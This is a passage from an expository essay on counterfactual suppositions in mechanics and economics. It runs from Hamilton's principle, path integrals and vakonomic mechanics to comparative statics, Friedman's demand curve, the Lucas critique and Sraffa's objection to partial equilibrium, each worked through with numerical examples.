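To justify them, he draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which holds, roughly, that "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Butterfield treats each path as a miniature possible world, and paths that differ less from the real one as closer worlds. For the ball, the change in action divided by $e$ is $33.3e$. This is less than 1 for every positive $e$ below 0.03, so if the ball had followed any of those paths,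 the ratio would have been less than 1. It is less than 0.1 for every positive $e$ below 0.003, and so on for any positive limit. Hamilton's principle amounts to all such counterfactuals, for every limit and every family of rival paths, so Butterfield reads it as an infinitely long conjunction of Lewis-style counterfactuals.

Lewis had already answered the worry about actual facts. Which worlds are most similar to ours depends on what our world is like, so a true counterfactual still describes our world, by comparing it with other worlds. In Butterfield's analogy, you describe Buenos Aires when you tell a friend that it is like a Spanish-speaking Sydney.

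This defence works especially well for the ball because we can work out the consequent of each counterfactual by arithmetic alone. The heights and speeds along a path determine its action, so, as with the sideways movement on the rising platform, we don't need to know what else would be true if the ball took that path.

The possible histories can also be eliminated, at least for what Butterfield calls simple systems. In these systems the constraints are ideal, do not change with time and limit positions rather than velocities, and the forces come from a potential energy that depends only on position. Hamilton's principle is then equivalent to Lagrange's equations, which do not involve rival paths. For the ball they reduce to $\ddot y=-10$. Lagrange's equations still apply to throws that nobody makes, so they use the two milder grades of supposition, but they do not require a motion that breaks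 the law.

Butterfield admits elimination is harder for systems that are not simple. The equations of motion may then hold when Hamilton's principle does not, so we can't treat the principle as another way of writing them. He believes elimination can still be defended but leaves the argument for another occasion. He also grants that someone could then regard the principle as a mere instrument and use it without believing it.

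The variational form is useful because an expression for $T-V$ with a required symmetry is often easier to guess than the equations of motion themselves. It also leads to Noether's theorems, which connect symmetries with conserved quantities. Not every imaginable law can be put into this form. Butterfield explains that the laws of mechanics can, because one function, $H$, determines how all the positions and momenta change. If each position and momentum had its own unrelated function, there would in general be no action to make stationary.

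### Does the ball aim for the hand?

To apply Hamilton's principle to the ball, we have to specify where it ends up as well as where it starts. This has long suggested that nature pursues goals. Veldman (2023) recounts in *Mathematizing Metaphysics* that the first advocates of least action, in the 1740s, claimed to derive it from a thesis about final causes, which are ends that explain the processes leading up to them. Veldman argues that this reading failed because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics, but the language of goals survived. In a lecture quoted in Terekhovich's *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015), Feynman told his students that a particle "smells all the paths in the neighborhood" and chooses among them.

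Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, gives two reasons to doubt that the principle involves goals. A goal is normally something good or best, but the action only has to be stationary, not minimal, and there is no obvious sense in which a stationary path is the best one. For example, if we follow a weight bouncing on a spring for more than half an oscillation, some nearby paths have a lower action than the real one.

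Glick's other point is that both endpoints are premises of the explanation. We explain why the ball took this path from the hand back to the hand, but not why it came back. We can see this in the example by stopping the clock after 1.5 s, when the ball is 3.75 m up and falling. The path so far is again stationary among all paths that end at that height at that time. We chose that endpoint, and any other point on the path would have worked as well.

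Glick prefers to see least action as a constraint on whole motions, like the conservation of energy, which can explain a motion without being a cause or a goal. A version of the principle carried over from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's relativity, which suggests that it is more than a by-product of one set of laws. Many physicists instead treat it as a consequence of the equations of motion.

### Feynman's path integral

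The rival paths play a larger part in quantum mechanics. In Feynman's path integral formulation, we calculate the probability that a particle goes from one place and time to another by adding up a contribution from every path. Each contribution is like an arrow of fixed length at an angle of $S/\hbar$, where $\hbar$ is about $1.05\times10^{-34}$ joule-seconds. Arrows reinforce each other when they point the same way and cancel when they point in opposite directions.

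Because $\hbar$ is so small, a tiny change in the action of a thrown ball turns the arrow many times. Among paths about 10% higher than the real one, a change in $e$ of only $5\times10^{-35}$ reverses the arrow, so neighbouring paths cancel. Near the real path the action is almost constant, and $e$ must reach about $2\times10^{-18}$ before the arrow turns by one radian. The paths in this narrow band reinforce one another, and their peaks differ by much less than the width of an atomic nucleus, so the ball appears to follow a single path. Hamilton's principle is therefore an extremely good approximation for large objects.

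In the path integral, the rival paths no longer break the law, because the quantum law is a sum over all of them. It is less clear whether they are real. Terekhovich reports that physicists generally regard them as tools for calculation, and notes that Schrödinger's and Heisenberg's versions of quantum mechanics are mathematically equivalent to Feynman's. Schrödinger's equation contains no sum over paths, so we can eliminate the rival paths here too.

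The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem has argued that the path integral rids the principle of least action of goals by explaining where the principle comes from. Glick is unconvinced, for two reasons. The paths generally run through an abstract space of configurations, not ordinary space, so it is unclear whether their "interference" is a physical process like two waves meeting on a pond. The derivation also treats $\hbar$ as zero, although its actual value is not zero. This second objection seems weak to me for thrown balls, where the error is far too small to detect, but it does mean that the classical principle is not strictly true.

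Terekhovich, by contrast, grants the rival paths a kind of reality. On this modal interpretation, a system moves along all its possible histories at once, in a "possible modality" rather than in the actual world. The idea comes partly from Leibniz, who thought that every possible thing strives to exist and that the most perfect succeed. Possible histories have an essence but do not actually exist, and the action measures how much essence each one has. The history with the least action has the most essence, so it becomes actual.

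The bouncing weight is a difficulty for this proposal because its real path does not have the least action, so ranking histories by least action would give the wrong one. The interpretation also makes no predictions beyond those of the ordinary path integral. Hamilton's principle requires only the action that each path would have, which we can calculate whether or not the path exists in any sense.

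### Rolling without slipping

So far the rival paths have been harmless, but the wrong choice of rivals leads to wrong physics. This happens with nonholonomic constraints, which limit how a system can move at each instant without limiting where it can eventually go. A coin that rolls upright on a table can't slide sideways, yet by rolling around it can reach any point and face any direction. If $\theta$ is the angle of its heading, $\phi$ the angle through which it has rolled and $R$ its radius, the constraints are

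$$\dot x=R\dot\phi\sin\theta,\qquad \dot y=R\dot\phi\cos\theta.$$

The standard way to choose the rival paths, which agrees with d'Alembert's principle, is to shift each point of the real path by a virtual displacement, such as a small roll forward along the coin's heading. The alternative is to admit only paths on which the coin rolls without slipping from start to finish. The Russian mathematician Valery Kozlov advocated this method in the 1980s and named it vakonomic mechanics, short for "mechanics of variational axiomatic kind".

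The two methods can disagree because the shifted points in the standard method need not form a rolling path, even though each shift respects the constraint at its own instant. Suppose a coin rolls at 1 m/s around a circle of radius 1 m, and we shift each of its positions 0.1 m forward along its heading, tapering the shift to zero near the ends. Over the middle of the path, the shifted positions lie on a slightly larger circle, but the coin's heading at each instant is unchanged. To follow them, the coin would have to skid sideways at 0.1 m/s. The standard method's rival paths therefore break both the constraint and the law of motion, while the vakonomic ones break only the law.

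For constraints on position the two methods give the same motions. For the rolling coin they do not, as Lemos (2021), in *Complete inequivalence of nonholonomic and vakonomic mechanics*, shows. In the standard equations nothing changes the rate at which the coin turns:

$$\tfrac14 mR^2\,\ddot\theta=0.$$

The vakonomic equation is

$$\tfrac14 mR^2\,\ddot\theta=R\dot\phi\,(\lambda_2\sin\theta-\lambda_1\cos\theta),$$

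where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are multipliers. To predict the motion, we now need their starting values in addition to the coin's position and velocity, and nobody knows what these extra numbers would mean physically.

The standard equations predict that a spinning coin on a slope will roll down a little, turn and climb back up while drifting sideways. On a 5-degree slope, a coin that faces across the slope, turns once a second and starts with its centre at rest would descend only about 3 cm before climbing again. Lemos proved that the vakonomic equations cannot reproduce the standard motion, whatever the starting values of the multipliers, unless the coin keeps a constant heading. He also suggests testing the prediction by flicking the rim of an upright coin on a gentle slope propped up by books. After a few tries, the coin can be seen to reverse and climb.

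### A ball on a turntable

Andrew Lewis and Richard Murray (1995), in *Variational principles for constrained systems*, compared the two methods in the laboratory. They fixed a plexiglass plate to a record turntable, rolled balls on it, and got the most consistent results with the heaviest. For a steel ball 2.54 cm across on a table turning at 45 revolutions per minute, the standard equations without friction predict that the ball circles once every 4.67 s, or every three and a half turns of the table. The measured period was 4.38 s, about 6% shorter.

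None of their vakonomic simulations resembled the ball's actual motion. They tried a range of starting values for the multipliers and for the ball's spin, varying one at a time, so the search was limited. But they also proved that, for some starting conditions, no choice of multipliers makes the vakonomic equations reproduce the standard motion.

Friction does not explain the 6% gap, because adding it to the standard equations changed the predicted period by at most 0.02 s. Lewis and Murray thought the main source of error was a table that was not quite level, and they had not set the ball's starting velocity precisely. The experiment is much better evidence against the vakonomic equations than for the exact accuracy of the standard ones.

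*Experimental comparison between nonholonomic and vakonomic mechanics in nonlinear constrained systems* (Kai, 2013) repeated the experiment because the original report omitted important details, and again found that the standard method did better. The University of Virginia's *Rolling Sphere on Tilted Turntable* provides a check without using rival paths. It applies Newton's laws directly and finds that the ball moves in a circle, generally not centred on the table's axis.

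The mistake is easy to make. The third edition of Herbert Goldstein's textbook included the vakonomic equations in 2001, and its new co-authors soon retracted them. *On the consistency of the Lagrange multiplier method in classical mechanics* (Lemos and Moriconi, 2020) still described the physical validity of vakonomic mechanics as controversial.

One reason is that the vakonomic equations may describe a different kind of constraint. Lewis and Murray explain two ways to approach a perfect constraint. If viscous friction resists the forbidden motion and grows without limit, the motion approaches the standard solution. If extra inertia resists it instead and grows without limit, the motion approaches a vakonomic solution. The rolling condition is the same in both cases, so we also need to know how the surface keeps the ball from slipping before we can decide which rival paths to compare.

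## Comparative statics: changing one condition of a market

Economists often want to know how a market would respond to a single change, such as a new tax, a late frost or a rise in customers' incomes. They calculate where the market would settle with and without the change, and compare the two. This method, called comparative statics, leaves out how long the market takes to get from one state to the other and what happens on the way.

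Take a country's weekly market for apples, where $P$ is the price of a crate in euros and quantities are in thousands of crates. Demand is the amount that buyers would take at each price, and supply is the amount that sellers would bring:

$$D=100-2P,\qquad S=3P.$$

The market is in equilibrium when buyers want as much as sellers bring. This happens at a price of 20, where both amounts are 60.

Price and quantity are endogenous here, meaning the model determines them. Tax rates, the weather and customers' incomes are exogenous, meaning they come from outside the model. Suppose the government taxes sellers 5 euros a crate. A seller who charges $P$ then keeps $P-5$, so supply becomes $3(P-5)$. Or suppose there is no tax, but apples come into fashion and buyers want 15 more crates at every price.

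| | Demand | Supply | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $100-2P$ | $3P$ | 20 | 60 |
| Tax of 5 on sellers | $100-2P$ | $3(P-5)$ | 23 | 54 |
| Rise in demand | $115-2P$ | $3P$ | 23 | 69 |

Both changes raise the price to 23, but the tax cuts sales by 6 and the fashion raises them by 9. So the question "how many apples would people buy if the price rose to 23?" has no answer until we know why it rose. A tax of 3 together with a rise in demand of 6 would also raise the price to 23 but leave sales at 60.

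*Counterfactuals in Economics* (Cartwright 2007) discusses the economist Stephen LeRoy's general rule that a supposition about an endogenous quantity is ambiguous unless every way of bringing it about leads to the same result. A supposition about the quantity of apples meets this condition if growers have already picked them and will sell them at any price, because the quantity then no longer depends on the price. If the quantity fell to 54, the price would be 23, whether frost or a shortage of fertiliser had caused the fall. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a similar point about engineers who ask what would happen if a steam pipe in a nuclear plant burst. When the consequences depend on the cause of the burst, responsible engineers have to ask about the cause.

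### Reasoning from a price change

The economist Scott Sumner gives his profession a rule in the title of *Never reason from a price change* (2010). He points out that people used more oil when it cost 147 dollars a barrel than a year later, when the price had halved. Demand had driven the price up and then down again, so students who expect high prices to go with low consumption get this wrong. Sumner advises asking first what made the price change.

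Sumner's *In economics, price changes don't have any effect, they are effects* (2014) compared two rises in the price of oil. The Arab embargo raised it in 1974 and consumption fell, while booming car sales in China raised it in 2007 and consumption grew. Sumner concluded that prices "are not a cause of anything".

Sumner's rule is too strong as stated, because a price is exogenous when somebody chooses it. The economist Nick Rowe had mentioned firms that set their own prices and governments that set legal rents, and a reader later objected that a trader who doubles the price of the tomatoes on his stall will sell fewer of them. Sumner accepted these exceptions and limited the rule to equilibrium market prices.

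A single small buyer can also take the price as given. If one household buys an extra crate of apples, demand rises by 0.001 and the price by 0.0002 euros. The household can therefore ask what it would buy at 23 euros without accounting for its own effect on the price. But it must assume that its tastes would be the same at 23 euros as at 20, and they may not be if the price rose because apples came into fashion.

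One household can buy another crate at the going price of 20 euros with almost no effect on that price. But if 15,000 households each decide to do so, they cause the rise in demand shown in the table, and the price goes up to 23 euros.

### Samuelson's method

Paul Samuelson gave comparative statics a general form in the 1940s, above all in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). An equilibrium condition holds both before and after an exogenous change, so we can differentiate it. Let $a$ be the exogenous part of demand, which is 100 at first. The condition is

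$$D(P,a)=S(P).$$

When $a$ changes, $P$ has to change so that the two sides stay equal:

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial P}\frac{dP}{da}+\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}=\frac{dS}{dP}\frac{dP}{da},$$

which gives

$$\frac{dP}{da}=\frac{\partial D/\partial a}{dS/dP-\partial D/\partial P}=\frac{1}{3+2}=0.2.$$

A rise of 15 in demand therefore raises the price by 3, as we found before.

The numerator measures an impossible variation, which is how much more people would want if demand rose and the price stayed the same. At 20 euros, buyers would want 75 and sellers would still bring 60, leaving a shortage of 15. The denominator measures how much the shortage shrinks for each euro added to the price. Buyers want 2 fewer and sellers bring 3 more, so the shortage shrinks by 5 per euro and a rise of 3 euros removes it. The shortage at 20 euros isn't an equilibrium, but we use it to find one, much as we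 varied $x$ without $y$ to find the total derivative.

Often economists do not know the slopes and want to know only whether the price would rise or fall. For this Samuelson proposed the correspondence principle, which draws conclusions about comparative statics from the assumption that the equilibrium is stable. Suppose that the apple price were 22 instead of 20, with both curves unchanged. Buyers would want 56 and sellers would bring 66, so unsold apples would push the price back down. Let the price rise in proportion to any shortage, at a rate $k$:

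$$\frac{dP}{dt}=k\,(D-S).$$

A small departure from equilibrium then dies away if $dS/dP-\partial D/\partial P$, the denominator of Samuelson's fraction, is positive. So if the equilibrium is stable, a rise in demand must raise the price, whatever the exact slopes.

Comparative statics can give a useless answer when the equilibrium is unstable. Suppose that sellers brought *fewer* apples at higher prices, so that supply was $180-6P$. The curves still cross at a price of 20 euros and a quantity of 60. After the rise in demand they cross at a price of 16.25 euros, so comparative statics predicts a fall in price. But at 20 euros there is now a shortage of 15, which pushes the price up, away from 16.25, so the market never reaches the new equilibrium. When many markets affect one another, knowing that the equilibrium is stable is often not enough to determine which way a price moves.

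Nick Rowe listed this kind of supposition as another exception to Sumner's rule. To check whether an equilibrium is stable, an economist deliberately reasons from a price change while holding the supply and demand curves fixed.

### The envelope theorem

A grower sells $Q$ crates at a market price $p$, and producing them costs $Q^2/2$. Profit is

$$\pi=pQ-\frac{Q^2}{2}.$$

Profit is greatest where $Q=p$. At a price of 10 euros, the grower produces 10 crates and earns 50 euros. If the price rises to 10.1 euros, the grower will produce 10.1 crates and earn $10.1^2/2=51.005$ euros. If output instead stayed at 10 crates, profit would be $101-50=51$ euros.

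| New price | Profit if output stays at 10 | Profit with the best output | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 51.0 | 51.005 | 0.005 |
| 11 | 60 | 60.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 150 | 200 | 50 |

The error shrinks with the square of the price change, so holding output fixed gives the first-order effect exactly. This is the envelope theorem. We can see why it holds by writing out the total effect of the price on profit:

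$$\frac{d\pi}{dp}=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial p}+\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Q}\cdot\frac{dQ}{dp}=Q+(p-Q)\cdot\frac{dQ}{dp}.$$

At the best output $p-Q$ is zero, so the grower's response drops out, however strong it is. To first order, a small change from that output leaves profit unchanged, just as in virtual work the forces on a balanced lever do no net work when it turns slightly.

This works only if the grower is at the best output. If a grower mistakenly produces 8 crates at a price of 10, and goes up to 8.1 when the price rises to 10.1, profit rises from 48 euros to 49.005. If we hold output at 8 in the calculation, we get 48.8 and miss about a fifth of the increase. We would still miss about a fifth with a smaller price change.

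The theorem also applies only to profit. Holding output fixed after the price rise gives the change in profit correctly to first order, but it is useless for finding the change in output, since it implies no change when the true change is 0.1 crates.

### What does a demand curve hold fixed?

The demand curve for apples shows how many apples people would buy at different prices, "other things equal". Alfred Marshall, who made the curve a standard tool, never gave a full list of those other things. In 1949 Milton Friedman started an argument about what they are.

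Friedman (1949) began *The Marshallian Demand Curve* by showing that the list of things held constant cannot include everything. If people's total spending and the prices and quantities of all other goods stay the same, then by arithmetic the amount left for apples is the same at every price. People with 100 euros left over would buy 5 crates at 20 euros and 4 at 25, however much they liked apples.

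Economists usually draw a demand curve by holding fixed tastes, money income and the prices of all other goods. The quantities of other goods can still change, so these assumptions are consistent for a single shopper. Friedman used the example of a subsidy to argue that they fail for a whole country. Suppose a country has no idle workers or land, and its households spend 100 euros a week on bread, buying 50 loaves at 2 euros each. The government subsidises bakers, which lowers the price to 1.60 euros, and pays for the subsidy with an income tax that leaves the amount of money people can spend unchanged. If households still spend 100 euros on bread, they now buy 62.5 loaves. They have as much money left for other goods as before, and the prices of those goods are assumed not to have changed, so they buy the same amount of them. But bakers can't make the extra 12.5 loaves without taking resources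 away from other goods, which would then become scarcer and more expensive.

Other prices, money incomes and the country's capacity to produce therefore cannot all stay constant while the price of bread falls in this way. Friedman preferred to hold real income (what people's money can buy) fixed. In one version, the prices of most other goods rise slightly as bread gets cheaper. In another, money income falls. Either way, the demand curve excludes the income effect, which is the extra buying people do because a lower price makes them better off.

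Friedman's repair has its own limit, because real income can mean either how well off people are or what a country can produce from fixed resources. Friedman acknowledged that the two agree only near equilibrium. Suppose a village can produce any mixture of loaves and fish adding up to 20, and the villagers judge a mixture by multiplying the two numbers. Their best choice is 10 of each. If a subsidy leads them to bake 10.1 loaves, they can catch 9.9 fish, about a thousandth of a fish less than the 9.901 they would need to be as well off as before. If they bake 15 loaves, they can catch 5 fish but would need 6.67. So we can hold both kinds of real income fixed, to first order, for a small change but not for a large one.

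Bailey (1954) took up the subject in a paper with the same title as Friedman's, *The Marshallian Demand Curve*, and Friedman replied in the same issue (1954). According to Salerno (2018), in *The "Income Effect" in Causal-Realist Price Theory*, the argument continued sporadically through the 1950s, and Leland Yeager named it the "Methodenstreit over demand curves", after the German word for a dispute about methods. In a 1960 review of the dispute, Yeager described Friedman's curve as the more modest one because it is not meant to account for every price in the economy, even by holding it constant.

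Economists still run into the same difficulty. Salerno's own derivation of a demand curve holds all other prices and the purchasing power of money fixed. Israel (2018), in *The Income Effect Reconsidered*, objects that if one price changes while all the others stay the same, the purchasing power of money changes too.

The dispute was partly about what Marshall meant, and on this Friedman's case is weaker. Marshall described poor families who buy more bread when its price rises, because they can no longer afford meat. This cannot happen on Friedman's curve, which always slopes down, and Friedman admitted that the passage fits the usual reading better. De Vroey (2004), in *On the Right Side for the Wrong Reason*, doubts that Friedman proved his reading of Marshall and cites the historian John Aldrich, who wrote that the text "is tortured until a confession is produced" in such readings.

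Both curves are useful in economics, and modern textbooks keep both under different names. The usual curve describes a shopper who finds cheap bread in one shop and so has more to spend on other things. A country does not become richer by subsidising its bread, and Friedman's curve describes this better when the subsidy is small.

### Which things belong in the clause?

The phrase "other things equal", or *ceteris paribus*, covers different kinds of factors, which Friedman sorted by how they interact with the market under study.

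- The price of pears affects the demand for apples, and the price of apples affects it in turn. We hold it fixed only for the moment, to find the direct effect, and then let it move.
- Incomes, tastes and the average price of everything else affect the demand for apples, but apples hardly affect them. We can leave them fixed throughout, as long as we remember to check whether they have changed for some other reason.
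- The price of bicycles has almost no connection with apples in either direction, so we ignore it.

Friedman added that the sorting depends on the problem and on how much detail the economist needs. It works for apples because they are a small part of the economy.

The wording of the clause can also change the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* cites the law that a rise in demand raises the price, "given that the quantity of the supplied commodity remains constant". Taken literally, this holds apple sales at 60, so with demand at $115-2P$ the price would rise to 27.5 instead of 23. To get 23, we have to hold the supply *curve* fixed and let the quantity move along it. Heating the gas likewise gave different results in a rigid tank and under a piston, because different quantities were held fixed.

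No list can include every possible disturbance. The philosophers John Earman and John Roberts mention mass irrationality, sellers who do not know what buyers want, and natural disasters, and see little hope of completing the list. A *ceteris paribus* law may therefore amount to the trivial claim that a regularity holds except where it fails.

Hausman tried to answer the suspicion with four conditions, set out in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992). Take the generalisation that people buy less of something when its price rises, other things equal. An economist may rely on it if it is

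1. lawlike, so that it is the kind of statement that could be a law and not an accident of one week's sales;
2. reliable, so that it is nearly always true, within some range of cases, once we allow for particular disturbances;
3. refinable, so that it becomes more accurate or covers more cases when we write further qualifications into it;
4. excusable, so that when it fails we can usually say which disturbance was to blame.

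The last condition keeps the clause from excusing every failure of the law. An economist may blame a failure on a report that apples contain pesticide, if there was such a report. Someone who says only that "something must have interfered" makes the law impossible to refute, like the student who defined virtual displacements as those on which the constraint forces do no work. In *Inexactness in Economic Theory*, Hausman (2023) also considers reading such laws as statements of tendencies, that is, of what one cause contributes to an outcome and so what would happen without interference.

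### Haavelmo's experiments and Cartwright's impostors

Economists cannot observe a demand curve directly. Official statistics record one price and one quantity a week, and each pair comes from a different crossing of the supply and demand curves. If only demand shifts, the recorded points might be (20, 60) and (23, 69), which lie on the supply curve. If only taxes on sellers change, they might be (20, 60) and (23, 54), which lie on the demand curve. If both change, the points may lie on neither curve.

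In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the economist Trygve Haavelmo interpreted an economic equation as describing a hypothetical experiment. The demand equation gives the quantity buyers would take if they were offered a price and nothing else about their situation changed. In a real market the price cannot vary in this way, so economists have to learn about the experiment from data produced differently.

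James Heckman, an economist at the University of Chicago, developed this idea. To find the effect of price on demand, we look for a factor that affects supply and has no influence of its own on buyers. A frost that cuts supply by 15 at every price raises the price by 3 and lowers sales by 6, just as the tax did. Dividing the second change by the first gives

$$\frac{-6}{3}=-2,$$

which is the slope of the demand curve. For Heckman, the effect of one cause on an outcome has a meaning only if that cause can vary while the other causes stay fixed.

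Cartwright calls the resulting counterfactuals "impostors" for two reasons. First, people who plan a policy want to know what would happen if the government carried it out, and a real policy seldom changes only one thing. A tax on apples might come with a health campaign, or shoppers might read about it and stock up. Second, in many systems the causes cannot vary one at a time, so Heckman's question has no meaning there. Suppose the cold weather that brings the frost also puts people off apples, lowering demand by 5 at every price. The price rises to 22 and sales fall to 51. Dividing the change in sales by the change in price now gives $-9/2=-4.5$, although buyers are as sensitive to price as before.

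Cartwright still believes that the slope of −2 measures what price contributes to the amount people buy, and that other methods may reveal it even when the weather affects both sides of the market. She objects to treating Heckman's counterfactual as the definition of this contribution, or as a forecast of what a policy would do.

Heckman holds that the hypothetical variation is part of specifying an economic model. In other work, he separates defining a causal effect from finding it in data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Cartwright also criticises, replied that an ideal change can be worth defining even if nobody can carry it out, because feasible experiments may reveal its effect indirectly.

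The apple market example supports Pearl. We learn the −2 from frosts, and we learn from changes in fashion that supply rises by 3 per euro. From these two numbers we can calculate that a tax of 5 would cut sales by 6, before anyone has imposed such a tax. The impossible variation is only a step in the calculation, as it was with the price of a larger house. But Cartwright is right that the prediction also assumes that the −2 we learned from frosts still holds when a tax raises the price.

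### The Lucas critique

In Haavelmo's example, a driver on a flat, dry road can find an exact relation between the pressure on the accelerator and the speed of the car, and use it to drive at any chosen speed. The relation fails if somebody changes the engine or the fuel. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it still holds after changes elsewhere in the system.

Robert Lucas applied this warning to the economic forecasting of his time in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments used models with dozens of equations, estimated from past data, to predict the effects of new policies. They changed the policy in the model and held the equations for people's behaviour fixed. Lucas objected that people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes those equations too. In past data, for instance, unemployment was often low when inflation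 was high. But if a government kept inflation high in order to lower unemployment, people would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, so unemployment need not stay low. Lucas's followers tried to build models from people's tastes and from technology, which they hoped policy would not change.

The same thing can happen with apples. Suppose we estimated the coefficient −2 from frosts, which buyers know to be temporary. When a frost makes apples expensive, some people wait for the price to come down. A permanent tax gives them no reason to wait, so they might cut their purchases by only 1 per euro instead of 2. Demand is then $80-P$, which still gives 60 at a price of 20. With the tax of 5, the price rises to 23.75 and sales fall to 56.25, a drop of 3.75 rather than the 6 we predicted.

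A smaller tax does not make the prediction better. With a tax of 5 cents, we would predict that sales fall by 60 crates a week, but they would fall by 37.5. The predicted fall is 60 per cent too large, as it was with the larger tax. The grower's change of output had only a second-order effect on profit because output was already at the level that maximised profit, but the buyers' new sensitivity to price has a first-order effect on sales.

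## Partial equilibrium: one market changes and the rest stand still

When apples came into fashion in the example above, their price rose from 20 euros to 23. That calculation assumed that the price of pears, the rent of orchards and the wages of pickers stayed the same. Economists call this partial equilibrium analysis, while general equilibrium analysis lets all markets adjust together. Strictly speaking, the other markets must change too, because households that spend more on apples have less left for other things, and a field planted with apple trees no longer grows wheat.

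### Marshall's pound

Marshall's *Principles of Economics* explains why economists set the other markets aside anyway. The whole economy is too complicated to study at once, so the economist puts inconvenient causes into "a pound called Caeteris Paribus" (a pound is an enclosure for stray animals). This narrows the question enough to give it an exact answer. The economist then lets the causes out a few at a time, which brings the answers closer to real life.

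Marshall illustrated the method with fish. Suppose that a cattle disease makes meat expensive for a year or two, so people eat more fish. We can ignore the weather, because good and bad fishing days cancel out over a year, and the number of children who grow up to be fishermen, because it changes too slowly to matter. The extra catch depends on how many sailors stay at home to fish instead of joining a ship, and how many old boats their owners can put back into use. These extra fish cost more to catch, so the price of fish rises.

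If people lose their taste for meat permanently, the number of fishermen and boats matters. Boatbuilders and net-makers may work more cheaply on a larger scale, and if the sea does not run short of fish, the price of fish may fall below its level before the disease. So the same rise in demand for fish can raise or lower the price, depending on what we hold fixed.

Marshall thought the assumption did no great "violence" to the facts over short periods. He worried much more about holding broad forces still for a whole generation, because even indirect influences can build up over that time.

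Cerina (2005), in *Marshall's ceteris paribus in a dynamic framework*, separates two assumptions that Marshall's phrase covers. The first is that other markets stay where they were while the fish market adjusts. The second is that nothing new, such as a war, happens in the meantime. Only the first supposes an impossible variation, since a year can easily pass without a war. Cerina also stresses that Marshall never denied that the disturbing factors exist. Marshall ignored them because he judged the resulting error negligible.

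### When is a market small enough?

Modern textbooks usually justify partial analysis by the small size of the market. Salanti (2026), in *How can Marshall be still alive after Sraffa's 1925/1926 devastating critical appraisal?*, quotes two advanced ones. Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green require that each consumer spend only a small part of their budget on the good. Munoz-Garcia adds that the good should be a small part of the economy.

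Suppose a household spends 1 per cent of its income on apples. If the price rises by 15 per cent and the household keeps buying the same amount, it spends an extra 0.15 per cent of its income on them. It will cut back on other things, but it buys hundreds of them, so the effect on any one market is tiny.

The labour market is too large for partial equilibrium analysis. According to the economics blog Uneasy Money, it accounts for more than half of national income, so a general cut in wages would shift supply and demand in almost every other market. Holding those markets fixed would leave out much of the cut's effect, including the fall in workers' spending.

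### Sraffa's objection

In 1926 the Italian economist Piero Sraffa argued that a market's small size is not enough to justify holding other markets fixed, because the supply curve raises a separate problem. He accepted that no market is completely independent of the others. Suppose a rise in the cost of apples slightly raises the price of cider, which slightly affects the demand for apples. The return effect is one weak influence multiplied by another, so we can ignore it. Sraffa objected to holding other markets fixed when growth in one industry directly affects the costs of other industries as well as its own.

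He began with rising costs. The supply curve for apples slopes upward if something growers need, such as orchard land, is scarce and becomes more expensive as they produce more. The consequences depend on how much of the land they use.

- If apples take up a large part of the land, growing more of them raises the rent that pear growers pay too. Pears become more expensive, some people switch from pears to apples, and the demand curve for apples shifts.
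- If apples take up a small part, growers can get the extra land by taking a few fields from each of many other crops. Rents hardly rise, and they rise for every crop alike, so the supply curve for apples is practically flat.
- If apples take up all of the land, the rise in rent affects nobody else. Partial analysis is then valid, but Sraffa thought that very few goods were like this.

We can calculate the error when apples and pears compete for land. Suppose that whenever apples go up by 1 euro, higher rents raise the price of pears by 50 cents, and that each extra euro on pears adds 1,000 crates to the demand for apples. After the change in fashion, the demand for apples in thousands of crates is

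$$115-2P+0.5\,(P-20)=105-1.5P.$$

Supply is still $3P$, so the price is 23.33 euros instead of 23, and sales are 70 instead of 69. Partial analysis misses a tenth of the price rise. It would still miss a tenth if the change in fashion were a hundred times smaller, because the missing part is a first-order effect.

Sraffa found falling costs even harder to reconcile with the study of a single competitive market. If each firm's costs fall as it grows, the largest firm can undersell the rest, and competition gives way to monopoly. If costs fall because of general progress, such as better railways, they fall in other industries too, and we can't hold those industries fixed. The supply curve therefore depends on savings that all apple growers share and nobody else enjoys, perhaps from a workshop that repairs only apple-sorting machines. Sraffa thought such savings were the rarest kind, and that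 a small increase in output was unlikely to produce them.

He concluded that for most goods we should treat costs as constant over small changes in output. The supply curve is then flat, so the cost of production alone determines the price. If a crate of apples costs 20 euros to produce no matter how many crates are produced, the change in fashion leaves the price at 20 euros and raises sales from 60 crates to 75.

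This conclusion is awkward because nothing determines how large a firm will be if its cost per unit and its selling price both stay the same however much it produces. To solve this problem, Sraffa abandoned perfect competition and started from monopoly. He observed that most manufacturers could produce more at a lower cost per unit but were held back by the difficulty of selling more without cutting the price. By 1930 he had decided that Marshall's theory should be discarded.

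The objection is logically sound, as the pear example shows. Sraffa's claim that it applies to all but a few industries is less secure, because he based it on general observations about industry rather than measurements.

### One firm and a whole industry

One cannot answer Sraffa by saying that a single orchard is far too small to affect rents or wages. David Kreps explains why in *A Course in Microeconomic Theory* (1990), the only advanced textbook Salanti found that discusses the matter at any length.

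Suppose there are 1,000 orchards with ten pickers each, and nobody else employs pickers. One orchard can take the wage as given, just as one household could take the price of apples as given. But the supply curve shows what all the orchards together do when the price of apples is higher. If each hires one more picker, demand for pickers rises by 10 per cent, and the wage goes up unless many more people are willing to pick apples at the old wage. However small the firms are, the effect on the wage depends on how much of the supply of pickers the whole industry uses, and on whether more can be hired at the same wage.

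Salanti points out that the condition in the other two textbooks concerns only consumers. Apples can make up 1 per cent of everybody's budget even if apple growers employ nearly all the pickers in the country.

### Replies to Sraffa

*The Conflict Between General Equilibrium and the Marshallian Cross* (Saglam and Zaman, 2010) traces how economists responded. Arthur Pigou, who had succeeded Marshall at Cambridge, accepted half of the objection. He gave up upward-sloping supply curves but kept flat and downward-sloping ones. In 1931 Jacob Viner restored the upward slope by letting an industry's growth raise the prices of its materials and services. George Stigler built a similar account into a textbook in 1942, and much of it is still in use.

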